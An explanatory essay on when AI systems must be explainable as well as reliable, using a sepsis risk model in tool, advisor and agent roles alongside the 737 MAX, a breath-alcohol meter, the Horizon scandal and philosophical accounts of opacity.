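# Tools, advisors and agents: when AI systems must be explained as well as reliable

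## Background: reliability, explanation and three roles

In AI research, explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced the output it did. Many of the most capable systems are opaque, meaning that a given person, often even the engineer who built the system, does not or cannot know the steps from input to output. People rely on thermometers, drugs and pocket calculators without knowing how they work, because they work. Some would judge AI systems by the same standard, while others hold that at least some of these systems must be explainable too. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), the literature on AI in medicine is divided over whether explanations should meet scientific and causal standards or whether good performance is enough.

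Whether an AI system must be explained as well as reliable depends largely on how it is used. For example, a program that uses a patient's medical record to score their risk of sepsis (a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs) from 0 to 100 could be used in three ways. A radiology department could use the scores to sort the day's scans, so that radiologists read those of the sickest patients first. On a ward, a doctor could see an alert that a patient probably has sepsis whenever the score passes a threshold. An insurer could run the same program on the records behind the bills it receives for sepsis treatment and refuse to pay wherever the score stayed low, with no person involved.

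If the model has a low error rate, the radiologist may not want much more. She will read every scan by evening anyway, and would mainly like to know for which patients the sorting goes wrong. The error rate helps the doctor less, because a rate over thousands of patients does not settle whether this alert is a false one. She would like something she can check against the patient's condition. The claimant did not choose the model and may never have heard of it. He needs to know why he was refused so that he can show the mistake if there is one. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes the philosopher Carl Zednik, who thinks it better to speak of "many Black Box Problems—one for every stakeholder". An explanation that suits an auditor with a degree in computer science may be of almost no use to a clinician.

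### Where the score comes from

Suppose the model is a neural network, which is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability p, which here is the score divided by 100.

The weights start random. Engineers put in the record of a past patient whose outcome y they know (1 for sepsis, 0 for none) and compute a loss, a number that grows as p moves away from y. A common choice is L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight w would reduce the loss, then takes a small step that way: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many records, usually in batches, until the errors on records the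 engineers kept out of training stop falling.

People designed the network's layout, the loss and the training procedure, and chose the records, but nobody wrote a rule for how much a falling blood pressure should count. If the finished network contains anything like such a rule, it is spread across weights that no one set by hand. Avoiding hand-written rules is the point of the method, as Buijsman (2023) observes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, because people can recognise a cat, or tell whether someone drives well, without being able to write down the exact rules they use.

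The sepsis alert has real counterparts, and not all of them are neural networks. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released one sepsis model in 2018 and a second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as a logistic regression (roughly, one weight per input) and the second as gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. As in a neural network, the numbers in both models come from data. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second model.

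### Functional reliability

Functional reliability is how often something does what it is meant to do under stated conditions of use. Test-set accuracy is how often a system's outputs match the known answers in one set of records. Test-set accuracy is evidence of functional reliability, but the quality of that evidence varies.

The usual measure for models of this kind is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled the outside studies, covering more than 900,000 patients at eleven sites, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

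The second model did better. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. Yet to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set its alert threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. At those thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, which may account for part of the gap. The model also needs a blood count to give dependable scores in the first hour, and the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases.

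A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on the same second model, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis. They got 0.62 when they counted every score separately, which is how a doctor sees them. Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop at their four sites, to between 0.72 and 0.83 over the whole hospital stay.

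The relevant measure of reliability changes with the use. For sorting scans, only the order of the scores matters, so the AUROC is close to the right figure. For refusing claims, it is nearly useless. On the ward, a patient who stays below the Michigan threshold has a 98 per cent chance of being free of sepsis, mostly because few patients there have it. Suppose an insurer uses the same threshold to refuse claims for sepsis treatment, and 900 of 1,000 claims are honest. If the model performs as it did on the ward, it misses 40 per cent of real cases, so the insurer refuses 360 honest claims, along with 83 of the 100 others. About four refusals in five would be wrong. This is only a sketch, since disputed claims will not look like ward patients, but the insurer could not have seen the problem from the ward figures without redoing the calculation for the new use.

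Error rates from the field need the same care. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth has made famous a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need. As HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains, the figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases may well appeal more often, so the rate for all denials could be far lower and can't be determined from this figure.

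### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a patient on the ward scores 41, the threshold is 37, and the doctor starts antibiotics. Someone who asks "Why?" could be asking for at least five different things.

- A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal causes that produced an output: which weights and intermediate values turned this record into a 41.
- A reasons explanation is an account of an action or judgement by the considerations for which someone made it. The doctor gave antibiotics because the patient's blood pressure was falling and she had a fever. (Whether a model can have reasons in this sense is a dispute of its own.)
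- A justification is an account of why an output or decision is correct or acceptable, whatever caused it: the culture grew bacteria and the kidneys are failing, so she does have sepsis.
- An institutional explanation is an account of why people may rely on the system in a given practice. The hospital tried the model on last year's adult admissions, and a committee approved it for those wards.
- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to be different: with a normal white-cell count the score would have been 33, and no alert would have appeared.

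Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. Engineers with access to a neural network can print every multiplication behind the 41, which is in a sense a complete mechanistic record. But there are too many operations to survey, and individual operations are hard to interpret (Buijsman 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*), so the printout does not help the doctor. A hospital that buys a proprietary model can have a sound institutional explanation from its own trial but no view of the mechanism at all.

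Epic's first model included antibiotics among its predictors, which Wong and colleagues name as one possible source of its poor results outside the company's own tests. Suppose a doctor correctly suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the order raises the score enough to trigger an alert. The counterfactual explanation is true (without her order there would have been no alert), and the output has a justification, because the patient is septic. But the alert tells the doctor only what she already suspected, and only someone who knew about the mechanism would notice this.

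Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws a related distinction between whether a model functions as designed and whether a model of that design is fit for the role people have given it. In his analogy of a wrong prescription, learning that a trained doctor wrote it establishes that she was entitled to prescribe, but not whether she made an error or used a faulty test. Knowing how a system functioned can also leave open whether it was fit for its role. A flight recorder preserves an aircraft's state before a crash, but the cause may lie with the maintenance crew or the operating rules, which data about the aircraft would not reveal. Writers on medical AI often miss such distinctions; *Data over dialogue* criticises them for rarely separating explanation from justification, and for favouring explanation when they do.

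### Tool, advisor, agent

A tool is something a person uses for their own purpose, and people judge it by whether it performs its function. An advisor is a source that recommends a belief or action to someone else, who then decides. An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without approval of each step. The risk model is a tool in the radiology department, an advisor on the ward and an agent at the insurer's. It is a minimal agent, with only two actions to choose from and a goal set by the insurer, but when the score is low it sends the refusal without anyone's approval.

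These are roles, and a system's place in a decision fixes them. Its architecture does not. Buijsman's 2026 paper recounts a case, from Zerilli and colleagues, of a health insurer that scores incoming claims by AI. When the score is high enough, the system pays out at once. When it is lower, the claim goes to an employee, who judges it without any help from the AI, and a good part of these claims get paid in the end. So one score makes the system an agent above the threshold and a sorting tool below it. An insurer short of staff could replace "send to an employee" with "refuse" in its workflow in an afternoon, without touching the model, and would then have a system that turns people down. (Automatic approval is nothing new: KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that decision trees have generated approvals for some time.)

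A system's role can also change while its official description stays the same. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 on a system at the insurer Cigna through which company doctors rejected claims without opening the patient's file. In two months they denied over 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Officially, a doctor decided every one. In the UnitedHealth case, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict had projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline, which makes the projections hard to describe as advice.

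Refusal of payment by AI with no human involved is an extreme case, at least in public programmes. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, began a pilot that uses AI to review certain treatments before it agrees to pay. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. It also reports a lawsuit for records that might show how the pilot works in practice. Private insurers use AI widely. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84 per cent of large health insurers in 16 states used it for some operational purposes, though the figure does not show how much of that use involves refusals.

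### Belief, action and what people are owed

Arguments about explainability often conflate three questions: whether someone may believe an AI system's output, whether they may act on it, and what they owe to the people it affects. Buijsman (2026) treats the first as a question of epistemic justification and the second as a question of normative justification. He explicitly limits his case for explanations to the use of AI systems and makes no claim about belief.

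On the ward, the share of patients above the 60-per-cent threshold who went on to meet the criteria for sepsis ran from 13 per cent at Michigan to 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University. An alert that reads "this patient probably has sepsis" is therefore false most of the time, and a doctor who knows the figures should not believe it. She may still be right to act on it. Let p be the chance of sepsis, B the benefit of catching a true case and C the burden of a needless check. Checking is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If B is twenty times C, p must exceed a value just under 5 per cent, and even Michigan's 13 per cent does. Counting every score separately, as Tuttle and colleagues did, lowers the chance behind a single high score to about 4 per cent, which is not enough. Starting a risky treatment straight away has a larger C and so requires a higher p, though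 the evidence for believing the alert is the same.

The third question concerns someone that calculation left out. This is the decision-subject, the person affected by what the decision-maker decides. On the ward, the doctor makes the decision and can talk to the patient, whereas the insurance claimant only gets a letter. Several of the philosophers Buijsman surveys think people should be able to present their case and influence what happens to them, even if the outcomes would be the same without it. Suppose the insurer has repaired its model, so that nineteen refusals in twenty are correct. The insurer may then have good grounds to believe that any given claim it refuses is unfounded, and refusing may save money that pays for other people's care. But the claimant whose hospital sent in the wrong patient's file still needs someone to tell him which file it sent.

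## Tools: function, failure and who must understand them

People who would judge an AI system by its results alone usually start from ordinary tools such as thermometers and kettles. They argue that if users of these tools need no explanation of how they work, neither does a radiologist who sorts her scans by an AI system's score. This is hard to dispute as a claim about users, but other people also deal with tools, and the philosophy of technology helps to work out what each of them needs to know.

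### Function and use plan

Peter Kroes, a Dutch philosopher of technology, holds that artefacts have a dual nature. A kettle is a physical object with a steel body, a heating element and a strip of two metals that bends in hot steam. It is also a thing for boiling water, but only because people designed it and use it for that purpose. Neither description can be derived from the other. Someone who had every measurement of the kettle but didn't know that people boil water could not work out from the measurements what it is for, and "a thing for boiling water" describes a saucepan just as well. An engineer's explanation connects the two descriptions by showing how the kettle switches itself off when steam reaches the strip, which bends and breaks the circuit.

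Most kettle owners know what the kettle is for and have a routine for using it. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas built a theory of artefacts around that routine, which they call a use plan. *Developing Plans of Use* describes a plan as "a series of considered actions" for reaching a goal, and treats designing as the making of such plans. An engineer who designs a kettle also works out that the user will fill it, close the lid, press the switch and wait for the click. Plans reach users through manuals, labels, the shape of a handle or somebody else in the kitchen. (Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, lists the unread manual among the facts of life that his account has to accommodate.)

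Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, define an object's function by way of its plan. Roughly, a person may ascribe to an object x the function of doing φ when:

- the person believes that x can φ, and that the use plan leads to its goal partly because x can φ;
- the person has grounds for these beliefs;
- designers chose x for its capacity to φ and passed the plan on to users.

The grounds can differ from person to person. An engineer has physics and test results, while a user may have only the shop assistant's word. A use plan can therefore be complete without explaining why it works, because it is a list of things to do, and someone else can have the knowledge that supports it. *Use Plans* singles out effectiveness and efficiency as standards for evaluating a plan, and a user can meet both without knowing why the plan works.

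Not knowing how a tool works becomes a problem in situations its designer did not foresee. The instruction "Do not run this pump dry" exists because the water also cools and lubricates the pump's seal. An owner who knows this can work out that a pump drawing half air is in danger too, which the manual may not mention.

Another Dutch philosopher, Maarten Franssen, analyses what people mean when they evaluate tools. To call something a good knife is to say that it has features that give anyone who wants to cut something a reason to use it, and to call something a malfunctioning pump is to say that it has features that give anyone who wants to move water a reason not to use it. Both statements refer to features without specifying them. A householder who sees that no water is coming out knows enough to stop using the pump. But a repairer has to find out which feature is to blame, and so does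 an inspector deciding whether ten thousand other pumps of the same model share it.

A tool that fails still has its function. Alvarado points out in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* that a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew, but also cites an argument by Floridi and colleagues that software cannot malfunction in the way a hammer can, because a word processor that fails to process words is not a word processor. Software also fails differently in practice. One pump can wear out while the pump next to it keeps running, and comparing the two reveals the fault. Copies of a program do not wear out, and if the program contains an error, every copy contains it. A computer can run the program exactly as written and give a wrong answer even though nothing in the machine is broken.

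### Failures too rare to count

The argument from ordinary tools has two premises: people rely on tools without knowing how they work, and they are justified because the tools are reliable. Its conclusion is that reliability is all anyone may ask of a tool. But the premises are only about users, while the conclusion covers everyone. Houkes and Vermaas, in *Technical Artefacts and Agentive Roles*, distinguish users from makers, product designers and manufacturers, and one could add product certifiers and accident investigators. Whether an answer is acceptable depends on who is asking. Alvarado notes that a doctor who consults a radiologist will be less content with opaque reasoning than a patient who receives a recommendation.

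A certifier can't judge an airliner's controls just by watching them work, as a householder judges a pump. Under American guidance, any failure that would destroy the aircraft should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours of testing is e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹, that is about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than three centuries.

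So certifiers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a dangerous failure requires two sensors to fail in the same hour, and each does so with probability 10⁻⁵, the probability of both failing is 10⁻¹⁰. This figure holds only if the sensors fail independently and the engineers have thought of every other way the same disaster could happen. Both conditions are claims about how the aircraft works, so for rare disasters, engineers derive the reliability figure from an explanation of the aircraft.

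### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor on the nose showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

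Boeing's reasoning was, in effect, about use plans. Pilots were already trained to hold the controls when a tail surface moved by itself and, if the movement continued, to cut power to its motor with two switches. If the remedy is the same whatever the cause, pilots don't need to know the cause. There is some evidence for this view from the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They had never heard of MCAS either, but with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely in Jakarta.

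The next day's crew did not get that far. MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed the nose back up, then started again five seconds later, so it did not look like the continuous runaway in the drills. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and height displays disagree. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but without the alarms that a false sensor reading would also cause.

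The Ethiopian crew knew more, because by then Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin. They used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface with the hand wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Pilots needed to know that MCAS existed, what triggered it, what its failure looked like, and that they had to bring the aircraft back into trim before it picked up speed, but they did not need the code. Investigators wanted to know much more, including why a single sensor's reading could move the tail, how the movement MCAS could make at a time had grown from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, and why the safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that about fifteen more could follow over the life of the fleet if nothing was changed. That estimate justified action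 but did not identify what to change. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had altered MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. Pilots now had to practise the failure in a simulator.

As someone who thinks reliability is enough could argue, the pilots seem to have needed only a better use plan, with no explanation of the mechanism. But whoever wrote that plan would have had to understand what a false reading would trigger.

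### The breath-alcohol meter

The user of a breath-alcohol meter is the police officer, whose use plan is to watch the driver for twenty minutes, take two breath samples and print the result. The driver is not using the meter for any purpose of his own, but in New Jersey a reading of 0.08 per cent or more is enough by itself to convict him of drunk driving.

When the state introduced a new meter, the Alcotest 7110, a group of accused drivers asked to inspect its software. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first resisted, but software experts for both sides examined the source code before the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Chun* (2008). The court found the meter generally reliable and let the state keep using it, under conditions that included giving calibration records to the defence. The experts had also found that the program could print a wrong result if the first two samples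 disagreed and the driver gave a third, and the court ordered this corrected.

This case supports both sides. The inspection mostly confirmed that the meter worked, as someone who trusts test results would have predicted. But ordinary trials could easily have missed the error. Suppose, using invented figures, that one test in fifty needs a third sample and that one in ten of those prints a wrong result. The error then affects 0.2 per cent of all tests, and a trial on 300 drivers has a better than even chance of missing it, even though the error rate for drivers who give three samples is 10 per cent.

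American rule-makers have not settled which machines need this kind of scrutiny. Proposed federal Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, would exempt "simple scientific instruments", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which wants the proposal dropped. A thermometer presumably qualifies. A breath meter is simple for an officer to operate but much less simple for an expert reading its code. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on the rule for now and announced further study.

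### The Horizon accounts

Sub-postmasters, who run local post offices in Britain, balanced their accounts with Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. They did not need to know how it worked until it showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that they cover the shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud and false accounting. PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. Someone who trusted Horizon could take that increase as a sign that the system was catching thieves, and individual defendants saw only their own cases.

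English law had changed just as Horizon arrived. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had kept computer documents out of evidence unless the party relying on them showed that the computer was operating properly. A 1999 Act repealed the section from 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was operating properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which had recommended the repeal, reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data, and that courts could extend to computers a presumption they already applied to mechanical instruments. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect. One reason to agree is that asking whether a machine was "operating properly" makes sense when its parts wear out, but Horizon's computers could run exactly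 as programmed and still show a false shortfall.

The presumption also puts the burden on the party who often knows the technology least, as PLC Magazine observes. A sub-postmistress who thought Horizon was wrong had to produce evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held it, and the Post Office was prosecuting her. A good overall record for the software would not have helped her. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software reports a false shortfall in one balance out of a thousand. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time but still produces 120 false shortfalls a year.

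In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's errors could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned a first large group of convictions in 2021, and an Act of May 2024 quashed hundreds more. *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (Davies-Jones, 2026), sent to a parliamentary committee, reports that by October 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 with quashed convictions.

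How far the presumption was to blame is disputed. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a press release from January 2025, attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and no presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. Section 69 was not much of an obstacle to computer evidence either, since in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's computerised tills were working. The Ministry concedes that changing the presumption could help defendants question computer evidence, but its main worry is delay, because so many prosecutions involve digital documents.

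Treating different kinds of computer evidence differently could limit the delay. As PLC Magazine describes the Ministry's consultation, the presumption would continue in some form for material that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. It would no longer cover material that software generates, including AI output, and prosecutors might have to prove that such software worked. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the consultation, outlined a finer scale, from rule-based systems through semi-automated ones to complex probabilistic AI.

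In early 2026 the presumption was still in place. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February amendment that would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. By March, peers were instead discussing a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules that would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how an accused person could make a case without proper access to the system behind the evidence. The bill has since become law. The rule changes that took effect on 5 October 2026, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), do not deal with computer evidence.

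Appeals involving Capture, the program that some branches used before Horizon, have now reached the courts. Lord Beamish told the same March debate that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had to piece together how it worked. The Post Office now opposes the appeals. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders quotes its chairman as saying that it is unclear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence. He may be right about some of the cases, but this is hard to settle decades later because the Post Office kept no account of the program.

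### When a user can do without an explanation

These cases support a narrower premise than the one about thermometers. Reliability is enough for a tool's user when someone else can explain the tool and nobody is accused because of its output. Whoever holds the explanation must also keep it and be obliged to produce it. Fujitsu knew of errors in Horizon during the trials, but its knowledge did not help the defendants. Product liability gives manufacturers one motive to keep and produce explanations.

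Defenders of the original premise are right that a tool doesn't always need someone who can explain it. Doctors prescribed drugs, and astronomers used telescopes, before anyone could explain how they worked. In such cases, people have to rely on a careful record of results instead. Defenders can also argue, mostly correctly, that the sub-postmasters lacked such a record. A list of Horizon's known errors is evidence about its reliability, and a court could have used it without understanding the code. But the list would have shown only that Horizon sometimes reported false shortfalls. To find out whether a particular shortfall was false, someone had to trace the transactions in that branch's accounts on particular days.

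A more promising answer is that an accused person needs a second measurement more than an explanation. A driver who disputes a breath test can have his blood tested. If the blood sample shows 0.03 per cent, he has strong evidence against the meter without anyone opening it. The blood test provides an independent check because the alcohol is in his blood whether or not a meter measures it. A Horizon shortfall, by contrast, was the difference between the cash in the branch and a figure that Horizon had computed. Unless the sub-postmistress had kept her own record of every transaction, nobody could check that figure without examining the system.

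When a tool has learned its function from data, it is also harder to find someone who can explain it. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts instruments whose makers fix in advance how a reading depends on the thing measured with instruments that learn this relation in training. Machine learning specialists often build the learned kind without being experts in what it measures, and the scientists who use it rely on reputation, past use and reported performance. An engineer can explain why a kettle switches itself off, but the people who trained a neural network may not be able to tell a doctor why it gave her patient a 41.

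## Opacity: when nobody can say how an output was reached

A doctor who asks why the sepsis model gave her patient a score of 41 may fail to get an answer for different reasons. The company may keep the model secret, she may lack the training to understand the answer, or nobody may know it. People call the model opaque in all three cases, but in the last one, forcing the company to disclose the model or training the doctor would not help.

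### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers mostly use a definition by Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result deserves belief.

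By this standard, a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one of its relevant elements, so a thermometer is opaque to most people who own one. Which elements are relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician considers part of the justification and another considers too trivial to state. Opacity can be temporary, as with New Jersey's breath meter, which was opaque to the defence's experts until they read its source code.

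Humphreys also defines a stronger notion: a process is essentially opaque to a creature if the kind of creature it is prevents it from ever knowing all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. The philosopher Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is irrelevant, since a programmer can read the log of a fast run afterwards.

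The length of the calculation is the bigger obstacle. A simple network with a million weights performs about a million multiplications for each output. Someone who did one every five seconds without sleeping would need about two months, or nearly 16,000 years for a network with 100 billion weights. Even then, as Creel points out, they might not understand how the steps worked together or how much each had contributed to the result.

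Humphreys later extended his idea to neural networks under the name "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) divides into two parts. The first is that people do not know the relevant details of how training updated the network. The second is that the resulting representations may have features that match no familiar concept. Alvarado and Humphreys asked in 2017 whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable.

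### Secrecy, training and scale

Humphreys's definition covers ignorance from any cause. Jenna Burrell separated three causes in a 2016 article on machine learning, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. First, companies and governments keep some algorithms secret. Second, most people cannot read code, even when it is public. Third, machine learning adjusts a huge number of quantities at once, which is so unlike human reasoning that a skilled reader with full access may still not follow how a program gets its results. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticises Burrell for never defining opacity itself, but treats the third cause as a variant of what Humphreys had in mind.

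The remedy for opacity depends on its cause, as Epic's two sepsis models show. The first was a logistic regression, so a statistician who had its weights could work out in minutes how much each input had added to a score of 41. If a doctor could not get that answer, the cause would be secrecy or her own lack of training, and publishing the weights with a short guide would mostly solve the problem. Reading all the trees in the second model might take the same statistician days. Several companies now publish every weight of a large neural network, but people learn little from those weights about how the network reached a particular output.

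Division of labour can also make a system opaque, even to its own makers. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes KIARA, a project to build a robot that helps emergency workers with hazards such as dirty bombs. Its AI components contain work by an unknown number of developers, possibly hundreds. Each may understand their own part well, but a police officer who sends the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory could not find anyone who understands all of it.

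### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel sets secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what skilled people with full access still do not know. She distinguishes three things they might know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
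- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Any of these can be missing while the others are present. Climate modellers add "kludges", local fixes that make a program work but have no basis in theory, and after enough of them nobody can state the algorithm the whole program follows. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted and computed it with two standard software packages. The results differed, and comparing them exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. A telescope on a high-altitude balloon can have a sound algorithm and sound code and still record wrong data, because cosmic rays flip bits in its electronics.

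Engineers can log every input and every intermediate value when they run a deep neural network (one with many layers). Creel thinks that, at least in smaller networks, they can also trace how each unit responds. But engineers lack functional transparency. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. People understand the training algorithm because they wrote it, but nobody can write down the rule that the finished network uses to tell sepsis from a bad cold.

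Even run transparency takes work, because the data matter too. Google researchers generated pictures of what their image network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, and the pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that none of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They could have looked at every photograph, but they had no reason to check for arms.

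### What a good test leaves open

Most people who use such networks do so because the networks have done well in tests. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, grants that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning and asks what justifies that trust. He goes through the grounds on which people trust other sources of information and argues that none of them applies to deep learning.

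The simplest ground for believing that an opaque model is reliable is a record of success. Deep learning's overall record is not much use, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good model, and those failures would not count against a model that works. So the evidence has to be the particular model's results on data kept out of its training. Duede argues that these results alone cannot justify belief in the model's reliability.

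Part of the reason is that a perfect test record can't rule out a low failure rate. If a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the calculation used for the airliner puts the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, at about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That would be 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the trials are instead 3,000 records from only 300 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong, the trials aren't independent and the limit rises to about 1 per cent.

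A high average accuracy can also hide poor results for a small group. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 5 per cent of patients, and 99 per cent of the time for everyone else, has an overall accuracy of 97 per cent (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60). The small group accounts for two-thirds of the errors. At a hospital where the group makes up 40 per cent of patients, the same model's accuracy would be 83 per cent. Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test set can contain plenty of unusual cases and still miss most of those to come.

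Testers can reduce these problems with more data and separate results for each group. Underspecification is harder to deal with. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good test results. Suppose a model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the doctor ordered a certain blood test and x₂ is 1 if the patient is seriously ill. At the training hospital, doctors order the blood test for all seriously ill patients and nobody else, so x₁ always equals x₂. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then give identical scores for every patient there, so evaluating the three models at that hospital cannot distinguish them. At another hospital, doctors order the blood test for everyone. A patient there who is not seriously ill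 scores 1 under the first pair of weights, 0 under the second and ½ under the third.

The effect also appears in real networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks did about equally well on photographs like the training ones, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that the training set did not include.

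### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known account. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

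The rule matched the records. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent them home, where their risk of dying would have been much higher.

Nobody had caught a neural network using the asthma rule, though people sometimes tell the story that way. The team assumed that the networks had learned the pattern because the readable program had. They also knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct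 the error by changing one weight.

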